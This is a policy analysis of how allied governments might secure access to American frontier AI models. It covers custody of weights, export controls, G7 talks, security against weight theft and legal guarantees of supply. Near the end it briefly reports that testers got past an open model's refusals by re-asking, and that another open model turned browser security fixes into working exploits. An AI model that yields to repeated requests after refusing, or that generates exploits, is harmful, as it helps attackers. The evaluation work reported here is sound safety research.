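Britain could also do more ambitious training if it started from finished weights. Isambard-AI would need a little over seven years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, but only about nine months to add a tenth as much training to a finished model of that size. The result would be a British variant of an existing model, perhaps better than the original in some fields. Building a next-generation model would still take a larger run, fresh data and many failed experiments.

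Custody therefore weakens a limit on frontier training but does not remove it. The holder avoids the first and largest expense, learns exactly how a leading model is built, and can use that model to produce training data for another. A supplier that trusts Britain may find this tolerable. A leaked copy would be a bigger problem, because a thief with a large cluster would gain the same head start without having made any commitments about how to use the model.

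Belfield suggests that, once the partnership has trained a model and moved on to newer chips, it could sell its old chips to the licensed bodies. This would make the problem worse, because those bodies would then have both the weights and chips that had recently trained a frontier model.

Belfield's own paper suggests a partial remedy: manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data with one another, which makes it hard to join thousands of them into a training cluster. Such chips could still serve a government well, because each server would hold a whole copy of the model and have little need to communicate with the rest. The limit would be less effective against fine-tuning on 15 servers. Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews their certificate. That would stop unauthorised training, but it would also let the supplier turn off the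 licensed body's service.

A cap on further training would be a less intrusive alternative. The agreement might allow each licensed body 1% of the computing used to train the original model, which for Grok 4 would be 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 27 days on Isambard-AI. That would be ample for fine-tuning but far too little to train a new frontier model. Inspectors could find the cap hard to enforce. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips and treats late replies as a sign of undeclared work. But most chips in a licensed body's data centre would already be busy answering officials' questions, so a late reply would be weak evidence of undeclared work.

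### The rise and removal of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set licence requirements for advanced chips around the world. The control, listed under Export Control Classification Number 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Grok 4 would have been at five times the threshold.

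The control did not apply to published weights, so a developer could publish a model's weights without a licence but might need one to give them to a single foreign ministry. An exception would have spared companies based in Britain, France, Australia and other close allies from applying for individual licences, so the rule was aimed mainly at companies based elsewhere.

The United States also claimed control over weights produced abroad if certain American technology had gone into making them, under what export lawyers call a foreign direct product rule. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the interim final rule's warning to American cloud companies about training a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights.

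The control hardly operated. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a main compliance date of 15 May, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The legal text stayed in place, and Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to decide whether such a press release legally counted as a rule.

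BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, removed ECCN 4E091 in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the entry among the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that the bureau rescinded. The new rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. In its press release, BIS (2026) discussed chips and servers but not weights. The removal looks more like regulatory cleanup than a decision to let allies hold copies of model weights.

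### What can still stop a transfer

Commerce no longer has a standing category for frontier weights, but it can still send an "is informed" letter to a single developer, as it did to Anthropic in June. A letter restricting the transfer of weights to an ally would probably be easier to defend than the June letter was, because weights sent to London would actually leave the United States.

The November rule added another power of this kind. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a provision that lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to export specified items to certain people or places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) shows that the provision is limited to items that might end up in data centres serving Chinese and other restricted companies. It therefore adds little to Commerce's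 power over weights sent to the British government and matters more for the chips that would run them.

American rules follow those chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts to provide a large amount of computing to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure on which an Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800. That comes to:

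12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

A British company that held weights under option 2 and sold access nationwide would have to count how much of its capacity went to Chinese-owned customers, including those based in Britain. Lawyers at WilmerHale doubted that BIS had the legal authority for every part of the rule, because Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. An operator that needs more American chips next year is unlikely to challenge the rule in court.

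Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that export controls on published weights work only at the right chokepoints. The same is largely true of a readable copy of the weights held by an ally. The United States could not recall the copy, but it could withhold further chips, spare parts and the next model.

A transfer can also fail without a government order. The developer may decline to sell, and no allied government can compel an American company to hand over weights stored in Virginia. If the developer has tuned the model on classified American reports, the release markings on those reports may also rule out the transfer.

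### The security burden

A supplier's best objection to custody is that someone might steal the copy. The usual yardstick is a set of five security levels that Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024, each defined by the attackers a site could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets.
3. Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders acting on their own.
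4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. The highest-priority operations of those same agencies.

A site holding frontier weights needs security level 4 or 5 to withstand a determined state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. Arnold argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that developers still operated like ordinary technology companies, and that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months.

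*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two accidents at Anthropic in March 2026. A wrongly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither accident released a model's weights, but both were simple mistakes of a kind that a state's spies would look for. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* in October that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. The published quotation is short and includes no RAND security level or supporting detail, but Irving's former job makes him better informed than most outside critics.

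Higher security levels require changes that a private laboratory would find painful. Belfield lists intrusive vetting of employees' finances and private lives, limits on foreign travel, bans on personal devices, and work in cramped, windowless rooms. Intelligence agencies already operate this way, so a copy of the weights in a British signals-intelligence building might well be safer than the original in California.

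The supplier's objection to placing weights with an ally is weaker while the developer's own defences are poor, as they are now. A thief needs only one copy and will try the easiest site first, so an extra copy in a well-guarded building adds little risk. The objection becomes stronger if developers reach security level 4 and an ally's licensed company does not.

The risk of losing the weights also grows with the number of sites that hold them. If each site has an independent 2% chance of losing them in a year, the chance that at least one of ten sites does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Option 2 could easily involve ten sites. Belfield also recalls Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Project's most damaging spy, who held British citizenship. An American official arguing against allied custody would certainly mention him, although several of the other atomic spies were American.

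At a small site, administrators could slow the theft of weights by limiting the outgoing connection to one megabit a second, which is enough because the model's answers are only text. At that speed, a thief would need 97 days to send out 1.05 terabytes, compared with a little over two hours at a gigabit a second. A national service for half a million officials would need a much faster connection, and the limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

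### Would a training site in Australia give Australia control?

According to reports, Anthropic may train models in Australia, which could place frontier weights on allied soil without any transfer to the host government. This is still far from a commitment. Marles, the minister, was describing what he wanted when he spoke of a "second home", and a company can open an office or rent a data centre in a country without training a frontier model there.

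If Anthropic did train a model in Australia, the Australian government would have some power over the data centre. Parliament could pass laws that applied to it, police could enter it with a warrant, and ministers could delay permits or interrupt its electricity. These powers would let Australia obstruct Anthropic's work but would not let officials use the model. Anthropic would hold the passwords and encryption keys, could manage the machines from San Francisco, and would probably copy the finished weights to data centres elsewhere within hours. If officials seized the machines, they might find only encrypted files.

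American orders to Anthropic would also affect the site. Under an order like the one in June, Australian engineers could lose access to a model they had helped to train in Sydney, while their American colleagues kept theirs. Commerce might find it harder to claim control over a model made entirely abroad, because the removal of ECCN 4E091 leaves the foreign direct product rule for weights with no category to apply to. But Anthropic would be unlikely to defy an order just because the servers were in Australia.

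A training site would still benefit Australian skills and industry. It would also give Australia leverage, mainly before construction, when Anthropic needs land, power and permits and has not yet spent its money. Australia could make approval conditional on a sealed copy of every model trained at the site, with an Australian keyholder, and on a reserved share of the site's chips to run the copies. After the site opened, Australia's main threat would be to close it, which would lose Australia jobs and investment.

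## The G7 "trusted partners" proposal and promises that would bind the supplier

Australia could bargain with Anthropic for a sealed copy of the weights and a share of the chips, but Anthropic cannot promise that the US government won't interfere with the arrangement. Allied leaders sought such an assurance at the G7 summit in Évian, France, which opened on 15 June 2026, three days after the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

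### The talks at Évian

Most of what is known about the proposal comes from three unnamed diplomats who spoke to Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post carried as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. They said that leaders had discussed opening advanced American models to selected "trusted partners". One said that representatives of several countries had talked about it with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Another said that the partners could be countries or companies. They would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

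It is unclear who proposed the scheme. The diplomats did not say, and *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes it as a reported "US-led coalition", which would make it a US project as much as an allied one. The reports also omit the details a recipient would most need, such as which versions partners would get, how soon after release, and on what grounds access could end.

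The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said on the record that he had strongly urged the United States not to keep its best models to itself. He called the suspension "strictly nationalist", but said it was good that American officials took the dangers of frontier models seriously (Broadband Breakfast, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). He expected progress on access within weeks, and argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

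Macron's account of what the leaders had agreed was more modest and did not mention a right to use anyone's models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, held at the close of the summit, Macron (2026) described a future "platform" on which democracies would set common standards for AI and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finalise it in September.

In Washington's public response, an unnamed White House official said the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model. The official neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

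None of the nine statements adopted at the summit mentions the "trusted partners" proposal. The one that deals with frontier models, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities, and a group of cyber experts to share information. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reported that the summit ended without an agreement on trusted partners, and that Washington would in any case define the status and could revoke it on its own.

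### What came of it by December

On 26 June, nine days after the summit, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected American institutions. He called them "trusted partners", a phrase the G7 proposal had used for a different group, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, which removed allied governments' most urgent reason to press for a scheme. Axios noted that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

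In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and agencies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports both claims. Both can be true if the administration picks the first recipients but leaves the release to the company.

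European governments also pursued access separately. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to settle the scope of a technology dialogue that was expected to include frontier models. A Commission spokesman said beforehand that the EU would not negotiate its legislation, which limits what the EU can offer in return. In Britain, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to frontier models, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

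No government had announced a trusted-partner scheme for states by December 2026, and it is not publicly known whether the ministers' meeting planned for September decided anything about access. Allies have instead received specific models through individual programmes, as ENISA and AISI did in the autumn. If a scheme emerges, its value will depend on how hard it is to revoke. Governments and companies have used at least six methods to make supply promises harder to break.

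### A published licence exception

Under an exception in the export rules, companies know in advance that they may supply certain customers without applying for a licence. The US already has one for close allies, called Strategic Trade Authorization. It lets exporters send many controlled goods and technologies to about three dozen countries, including Britain, France, Australia and Japan, if the recipient first gives written assurances about how it will handle them.

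Commerce could write a similar exception for the use of frontier models, which would give a company that received an ambiguous order a list of customers it could safely keep serving. But under the regulations, Commerce may suspend or revoke any exception without notice. Nearly all exceptions are also unavailable when Commerce imposes a licence requirement under the military-intelligence rule, one of the two grounds Lutnick cited in June. The letter that cut off access would therefore have removed the exception too. The exception would mainly have been useful two weeks later, as a ready-made list of allies when Lutnick was choosing who could regain access to Mythos 5.

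### Treaties and acts of Congress

A statute is stronger because Commerce cannot waive it. In December 2023, Congress passed a law to ease defence trade within AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. It required the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most arms-export licensing once the department certified that their export controls were comparable. The exemption took effect in September 2024, with a list of excluded technologies. A similar law for AI could bar Commerce from requiring a licence when a named allied government uses an American model. Under such a law, an order like the one in June would have been unlawful for those governments' use. Anthropic could have kept their accounts open without checking anyone's nationality, because it would know which accounts belonged to a ministry.

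Congress has also protected customers from sudden embargoes. After President Carter stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, farmers complained that foreign buyers no longer trusted American supply. Congress then barred Presidents from blocking agricultural exports already under contract and due for delivery within 270 days, unless the President has declared a national emergency or Congress has declared war. In June, the same protection for AI contracts would have given allied customers about nine months of continued access, unless Trump declared an emergency, which he could have done that evening. The declaration would have been public, unlike Lutnick's confidential letter.

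Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain by statute in 1946, then amended the law in 1958 to allow it again. The two governments signed an agreement, still in force, to exchange nuclear-weapons information. As signed, it let either side end those exchanges only at the end of a fixed term of five or ten years and with a year's notice. If a similar agreement had covered frontier models, the June order, which annoyed an ally, would also have broken an American international obligation.

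Even a treaty isn't permanent, since a later act of Congress can override it in American courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a President may withdraw from one unilaterally. A treaty is also hard to obtain because the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds majority, and several generations of models could be released before that happens.

### A contractual notice period

Google Cloud's general terms have long promised customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, except when the law requires the change. Other providers would almost certainly need the same exception. In June, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. A notice period in a customer's contract could not have extended that deadline, because a company cannot agree by contract to disobey its government.

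Notice clauses protect against the company's own decisions, such as retiring a model or leaving a market. For protection against a suspension by the US government, the government itself has to promise notice. It might accept a clause that gave allied ministries 30 days' notice before a suspension took effect and limited them to defensive work during that period. In June, this would have covered all 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

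### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft published a set of commitments to its European customers. It promised to use every legal means available, including litigation, to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, so that they could enforce it.

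Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Trump had imposed sanctions on Khan in February over the court's investigation of Israel, and American companies risked penalties if they provided services to him. Many European politicians took this as proof that an American company would cut off an institution on the US government's orders.

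Microsoft, by contrast, said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had at no point suspended services to the court itself. In both accounts, Khan lost his email because of the sanctions, but they differ on who made the decision. The court may have removed him, or accepted his removal, to protect everyone else's service, but neither side has published enough to settle this. The *New York Times* later reported that Microsoft had changed its policies, and that four judges whom the United States sanctioned in June 2025 kept their accounts. The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

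The episode doesn't show that Microsoft broke its April promise, because the contacts began before the promise existed, the court is not a national government, and an order to stop serving one man is not an order to suspend cloud operations. But those are also gaps in the promise, since a government could cut off a single ministry or official without triggering a clause about suspending cloud operations across a whole continent.

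In June 2026, a duty to litigate would have obliged Anthropic to sue at once, instead of leaving that to a customer like Legion. Allies would still have lost the service unless a judge blocked the order. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so Anthropic would have been left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic won a temporary block on the Pentagon's measures against it about a month after Hegseth announced them, which was fairly quick for a court but would have been too slow for Fable 5. The duty is more valuable against a long suspension of service, and it might discourage officials from relying on a weak legal theory.

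### A copy in escrow

Microsoft's commitments also include a form of escrow. The company said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use the code if Microsoft had to stop serving them. The promise covers Microsoft's code but not the weights of the OpenAI models it sells.

An escrowed copy of the weights would protect an ally better, if the keyholders could release it without American consent. But the usual terms might not have helped in June. Weights due for release after a 30-day suspension would have stayed in escrow, because Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The order also came only three days after Fable 5 launched, so the developer would have had to deposit the weights on launch day. A state that wants escrow for cyber defence should ask for release after a few days' suspension. For other work, it can rely on an older model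 and accept a longer wait.

### Mutual dependence and the San Francisco Declaration

Allies also have things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory AI chips use. Chavez argues that countries gain leverage by helping to produce AI systems, because keeping the network running becomes a shared problem and not just an American decision.

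Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure AI supply chains, formalises some of this dependence. In its founding declaration, as quoted by Chavez, signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest any of these texts comes to promising access, but "endeavor" commits the United States only to try. The diplomats at Évian also used the phrase "trusted partners". In August the State Department followed with a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, as described in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

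The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is mostly about protection. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to the State Department's release, quoted in The National, the participants share an understanding of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, and call safeguarding them a "shared endeavour". They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, Anews reported. A signatory could raise model access in the adoption group, but the published terms don't entitle it to a model. An American official could even cite the declaration to justify keeping a new model in the United States, because it treats software and knowledge as things to keep from hostile actors.

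Pax Silica membership did not protect countries' access to Fable 5 in June. The United Arab Emirates had joined at the beginning of the year and lost access with everyone else. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while the restrictions were still in force, but joining did not get them an exemption.

Mutual dependence failed to prevent the order partly because the two sides' threats would take effect at different speeds. Washington can stop a hosted model in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, American chip production would suffer over months or years, but so would Dutch jobs, and ASML needs American components. Mutual dependence therefore deters a long cut-off better than a short one. It also protects Britain less than the Netherlands or South Korea, because Britain's main assets, such as AISI's skill in testing, are easier to do without.

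### Trahan's call for priority access

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said after the November midterm elections that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries should get priority access to the most capable American models. She thinks the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from those partners, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which reworks an Australian newspaper interview. She also wants a shared "Western stack" of software.

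Priority alone would have changed nothing in June, when the service closed to everyone. Her proposal would also leave out France, Germany and Japan. It would become a constraint only if Congress made it an exemption from licensing, as it did for AUKUS.

The elections somewhat improved the prospects for such a law. Democrats won a majority in Congress, and Trahan is already working on AI legislation with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. But Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Trahan said "you never know" what deal the president will sign. Allies might do better to ask for a clause in a bill that the administration wants. The Remote Access Security Act is a candidate, though it will lapse in January and need to be reintroduced unless the Senate passes it first. Supporting it would be risky for allies, because the Act would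 also give Commerce a firm legal basis for orders like the one in June. If negotiators dropped the allied exemption at the last minute, allies would be worse off.

### Why Washington would refuse to bind itself

American officials have serious reasons to keep their discretion. They would be promising access to models that nobody has built or tested yet. The government received a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of release, and the next discovery could be worse. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has argued against fixed rules even for American companies. He said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

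This is a good argument for being able to suspend a dangerous model, but not for suspending it only for foreigners. Criminals in the United States can exploit a flawed safeguard as easily as criminals abroad. The United States could promise that an allied government would lose access to a model only when comparable American institutions did, and would regain it at the same time. The European Commission asked for something similar in June when it said that security measures should not discriminate against partners. Under this rule, Lutnick could still have stopped Mythos 5 on 12 June, but he would have had to include allied agencies when he reopened it on the 26th.

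Equal treatment does not address officials' fear that a partner's staff, contractors or companies will pass a model's capabilities to China. Macron accepted at Évian that democracies must keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes. An ally could meet this concern by adopting export controls and security vetting that the United States certifies as comparable to its own, as Britain and Australia did for AUKUS. Washington could then end access for a stated reason, such as a failed inspection, and the ally would know in advance what it had to do to keep access.

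Leverage is the hardest interest to bargain away. If access is useful for pressing Europe on trade or regulation, every binding promise reduces Washington's leverage. Macron replies that customers will leave a supplier who cuts them off. He is probably right over several years, but an administration in the middle of a dispute may not look that far ahead.

If Britain promised not to train frontier models in exchange for access, the United States would also need leverage to enforce that promise. Washington would want to stop supplying Britain if it secretly began a large training run. The agreement could allow this once an independent body had confirmed the breach, and rule out suspension over unrelated disputes. Britain's remedy would be much slower. If Washington broke its promise, Britain would be free to train a frontier model again, but it would first have to find the chips, electricity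 and people. Britain therefore has good reason to ask for the stronger devices, a statute and an escrowed copy, before it gives its own promise.

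## How the six forms compare

A statute or an escrowed copy can make access harder to withdraw, but neither expands what the access includes. For example, Britain could gain a permanent right to test every American model before release and still have no model to use. A recipient therefore needs to know how much of its loss each form makes up for, and how much of that would remain if access were cut off.

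### What each form makes up for

In the table, "high" means that the form replaces most of what the state lost, "medium" means part of it, and "low" means little or none of it. The ratings are judgements. The custody ratings assume a readable copy of the weights. They are the least certain because they rely on Belfield's partnership proposal and on arithmetic about servers, and there is no working arrangement to check them against.

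| Form | Use | Assurance | Secrecy | Adapting and inspecting | Industry and skills | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed capacity | High: NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month | Low: June's letter would have overridden a reservation | Low: NATO's queries could reveal its weak points | Low: public safeguards block some cyber work | Low: NATO's agency learns only its token needs | Low: a US priority order would come first |
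| Restricted version | High: Glasswing's partners found 10,000 serious flaws | Low: US institutions regained Mythos 5 first | Low: Anthropic keeps queries for 30 days | Medium: fewer filters, but Anthropic sets the permitted uses | Low: ENISA practised fixing flaws, not training models | Low: ENISA waited five months |
| On-premises deployment | Medium: isolated sites may get older Gemini models | Medium: Google can end support but not switch the model off | High: no outside connection, though Google may supply staff | Medium: many Mistral weights are open; Gemini's are not | Medium: France's orders support Mistral; Britain's go to Google | Medium: Britain could install Mistral beside Gemini |
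| Fine-tuning rights | Medium: gains are unproven, and public offers exclude flagships | Low: OpenAI is closing its service | Low: training files go to the provider | Medium: Australia could own its adapter but not the base model | Medium: staff learn to prepare data and grade answers | Low: an adapter is useless without its base model |
| Early evaluation access | Low: AISI's four days were for testing only | Low: Anthropic did not send Mythos 5.1 | Low: tests do nothing for a ministry's own queries | Medium: AISI can find faults but not order repairs | Medium: AISI's staff learn to test models, not to train them | Medium: Canada wanted AISI's skill; Washington may soon need it less |
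| Custody of weights | High, if the state has enough servers | High for the held model; the next may never come | High: queries stay on the recipient's machines | High: the holder can retrain the weights | Medium: Belfield's licensed bodies could study a leading model | Medium: a member could leave with its copy, but still needs chips |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because departments value the losses differently. A tax office may care about little except use, while an intelligence service could reject any form that sends its queries abroad. No form rates above medium on industry and skills, because even a state with readable weights receives a finished model, and its engineers make none of the choices that went into training it.

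Open-weight models offer some of these benefits without any promise in return. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes them as a base that "providers can’t change or deprecate". A downloaded model run on the state's own machines would rate high on assurance, secrecy and adaptation. For a state willing to use an open-weight model, custody of a closed model mainly adds better performance, and its value depends on how long closed models stay ahead.

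### What the supplier can take back

Encrypted custody has its own row here because it differs so much from a readable copy.

| Form | Who can revoke it | How | Notice | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed capacity | Developer, cloud company or US government | Disabled key, letter or priority order | None in June | Past answers and repaired flaws |
| Restricted version | Developer or US government | Filters switched back on, or a name left off Commerce's list | None in June | Past answers and repaired flaws |
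| On-premises deployment, air-gapped | Supplier, by choice or under a US order | No more patches, staff or parts | None for patches, but the model keeps running | A working model that ages |
| Fine-tuning rights, hosted | Developer or US government | Retirement of the base model, or an order | Three months from OpenAI in October; none under an order like June's | Examples, graders and test questions |
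| Early evaluation access | Developer, or the White House by request | The next model does not arrive | None for Mythos 5.1 | AISI's staff, tests and findings |
| Custody, encrypted | Whoever controls the key | Key withheld | 30 minutes on Google's connected server; perhaps months with a dated key | Nothing readable |
| Custody, readable | Nobody, for the copy held | US can still withhold chips and the next model | Not needed for the copy | The whole model |

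On these ratings, the forms that compensate most tend to be the hardest for the supplier to take back. Readable custody ranks first on both measures, and an air-gapped installation ranks second. This is partly automatic, because assurance is one of the six losses and a form that is easy to revoke must do badly on it. But custody and the air-gapped installation still come out ahead on the other five losses. Because a state with readable weights can run them on its own machines, it needs nobody's permission to use them, and nobody else reads its queries or limits its training.

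The pattern does not hold for a department that cares only about using the best model. Guaranteed capacity would serve it better than an older Gemini model running on its own premises, even though the US government could end the service within hours.

Encrypted custody is the clearest exception. The supplier keeps the key, so a recipient should value an encrypted copy as hosted access with better secrecy, whatever the supplier calls it.

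Early evaluation is an exception for the opposite reason. It compensates for very little, but nobody can take back what AISI has already learned.

### A total cut-off over twelve months

Suppose the US government cuts Britain off completely on 3 December 2026. American developers close British accounts, withdraw their support staff and stop sending models and updates. Machines already in Britain keep running, and Britain can still download open-weight models.

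Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data collected on 1 September 2026, it found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Its trend line reaches about 169 on 3 December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be:

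14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points.

Yet Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points over the same period, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two figures differ mainly because the four-month estimate uses a lenient standard for matching a closed model. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Using both gaps, 5 points and 8, is safer.

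A held copy doesn't improve, while open models keep rising with the frontier. If the copy starts level with the frontier and open models start G points below it, the copy's lead after m months is:

lead = G − 14m/12.

The copy's lead over open models disappears after four months if G is 4.7, and after nearly seven months if G is 8. After a year, the copy is 14 points behind the frontier and open models are 5 to 8 points behind, so the copy is well below models that anyone can download.

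Under every form, Britain could run the best open model on whatever servers it owned. The table shows what it would have besides that.

| Form | Day one | After four months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed capacity | Past answers | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Restricted version | Repaired flaws | Repairs still hold, but attackers have newer models | New code has gone a year without the best checks |
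| On-premises deployment | Installed model, as far behind as it already was | 5 points further behind, without new patches | 14 points further behind, if certificates and accreditation have lasted |
| Fine-tuning rights, hosted | Examples, graders and test questions | An open model tuned on the same examples | A newer open model, tuned again |
| Early evaluation access | AISI's staff and tests | A tested choice among open models | Fewer staff, perhaps, and tests that may be too easy |
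| Custody, readable | A model level with the frontier | 5 points behind; level with open models or about 3 points ahead | 14 points behind; 6 to 9 points below open models |

An encrypted copy would match the readable one until the machine next needed the key.

More recent figures support a lead of about three to six months. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the index, five points below Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, 133 days earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a frontier score and the first open-weight model to reach it. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

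Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. On Raschka's measure, a copy of Fable 5 would therefore have given a ministry that refused to use Chinese models an advantage of just under six months.

A late copy gives less of an advantage, since a model that reaches Britain three months after its release has already lost three months of its lead. In an extreme case, the installed model is behind from the start. If the Ministry of Defence is running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which neither side has confirmed, its model scores about 146 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points below Kimi K3, which is free to download. Gemini might still be useful because officials have approved it for secret material and connected it to the ministry's software.

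### How far to trust the example

The calculation assumes that developers keep releasing open weights. In late 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral released those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. If releases stopped on the day of the cut-off, the open models Britain could download would stay 5 to 8 points below its held copy. Custody therefore also insures against an end to open releases, which Abecassis and colleagues think security agencies may cause.

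An average index may also be a poor guide to the work that matters. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber-security, which matches the range in the example. The lower figure comes from short tasks that test one skill, and the higher one from long simulated attacks. More recently, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models, although it trailed by only five points on the general index. In finance, the gap may have closed for some work, since PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

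A cyber agency should therefore expect a held copy to stay useful for about seven months, and a finance ministry should expect a much shorter period. The agency would still get real help from an open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused AISI's testers only occasionally, and they got past the refusals by asking again, so a defender would not need a place in Daybreak to use it. Attackers can use open models just as freely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

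Finally, the example assumes that restricted models are not far ahead of public ones. This is true of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. But Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. Both would make the true gap larger than 8 points. If a supplier gave Britain a copy of an unreleased model six months ahead of the public frontier, the copy's lead over open models would last 10 to 13 months.

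### Three strategies for a middle-sized state

The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia should try to influence how Washington shares its models instead of training a frontier model itself. It cites forecasts that training one will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI, but none has produced a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. The Centre argues that a state needs the best model with the least delay to find malware or support troops. It proposes giving trusted allies priority, or creating access tiers that reserve stronger models for security agencies and vetted defenders.

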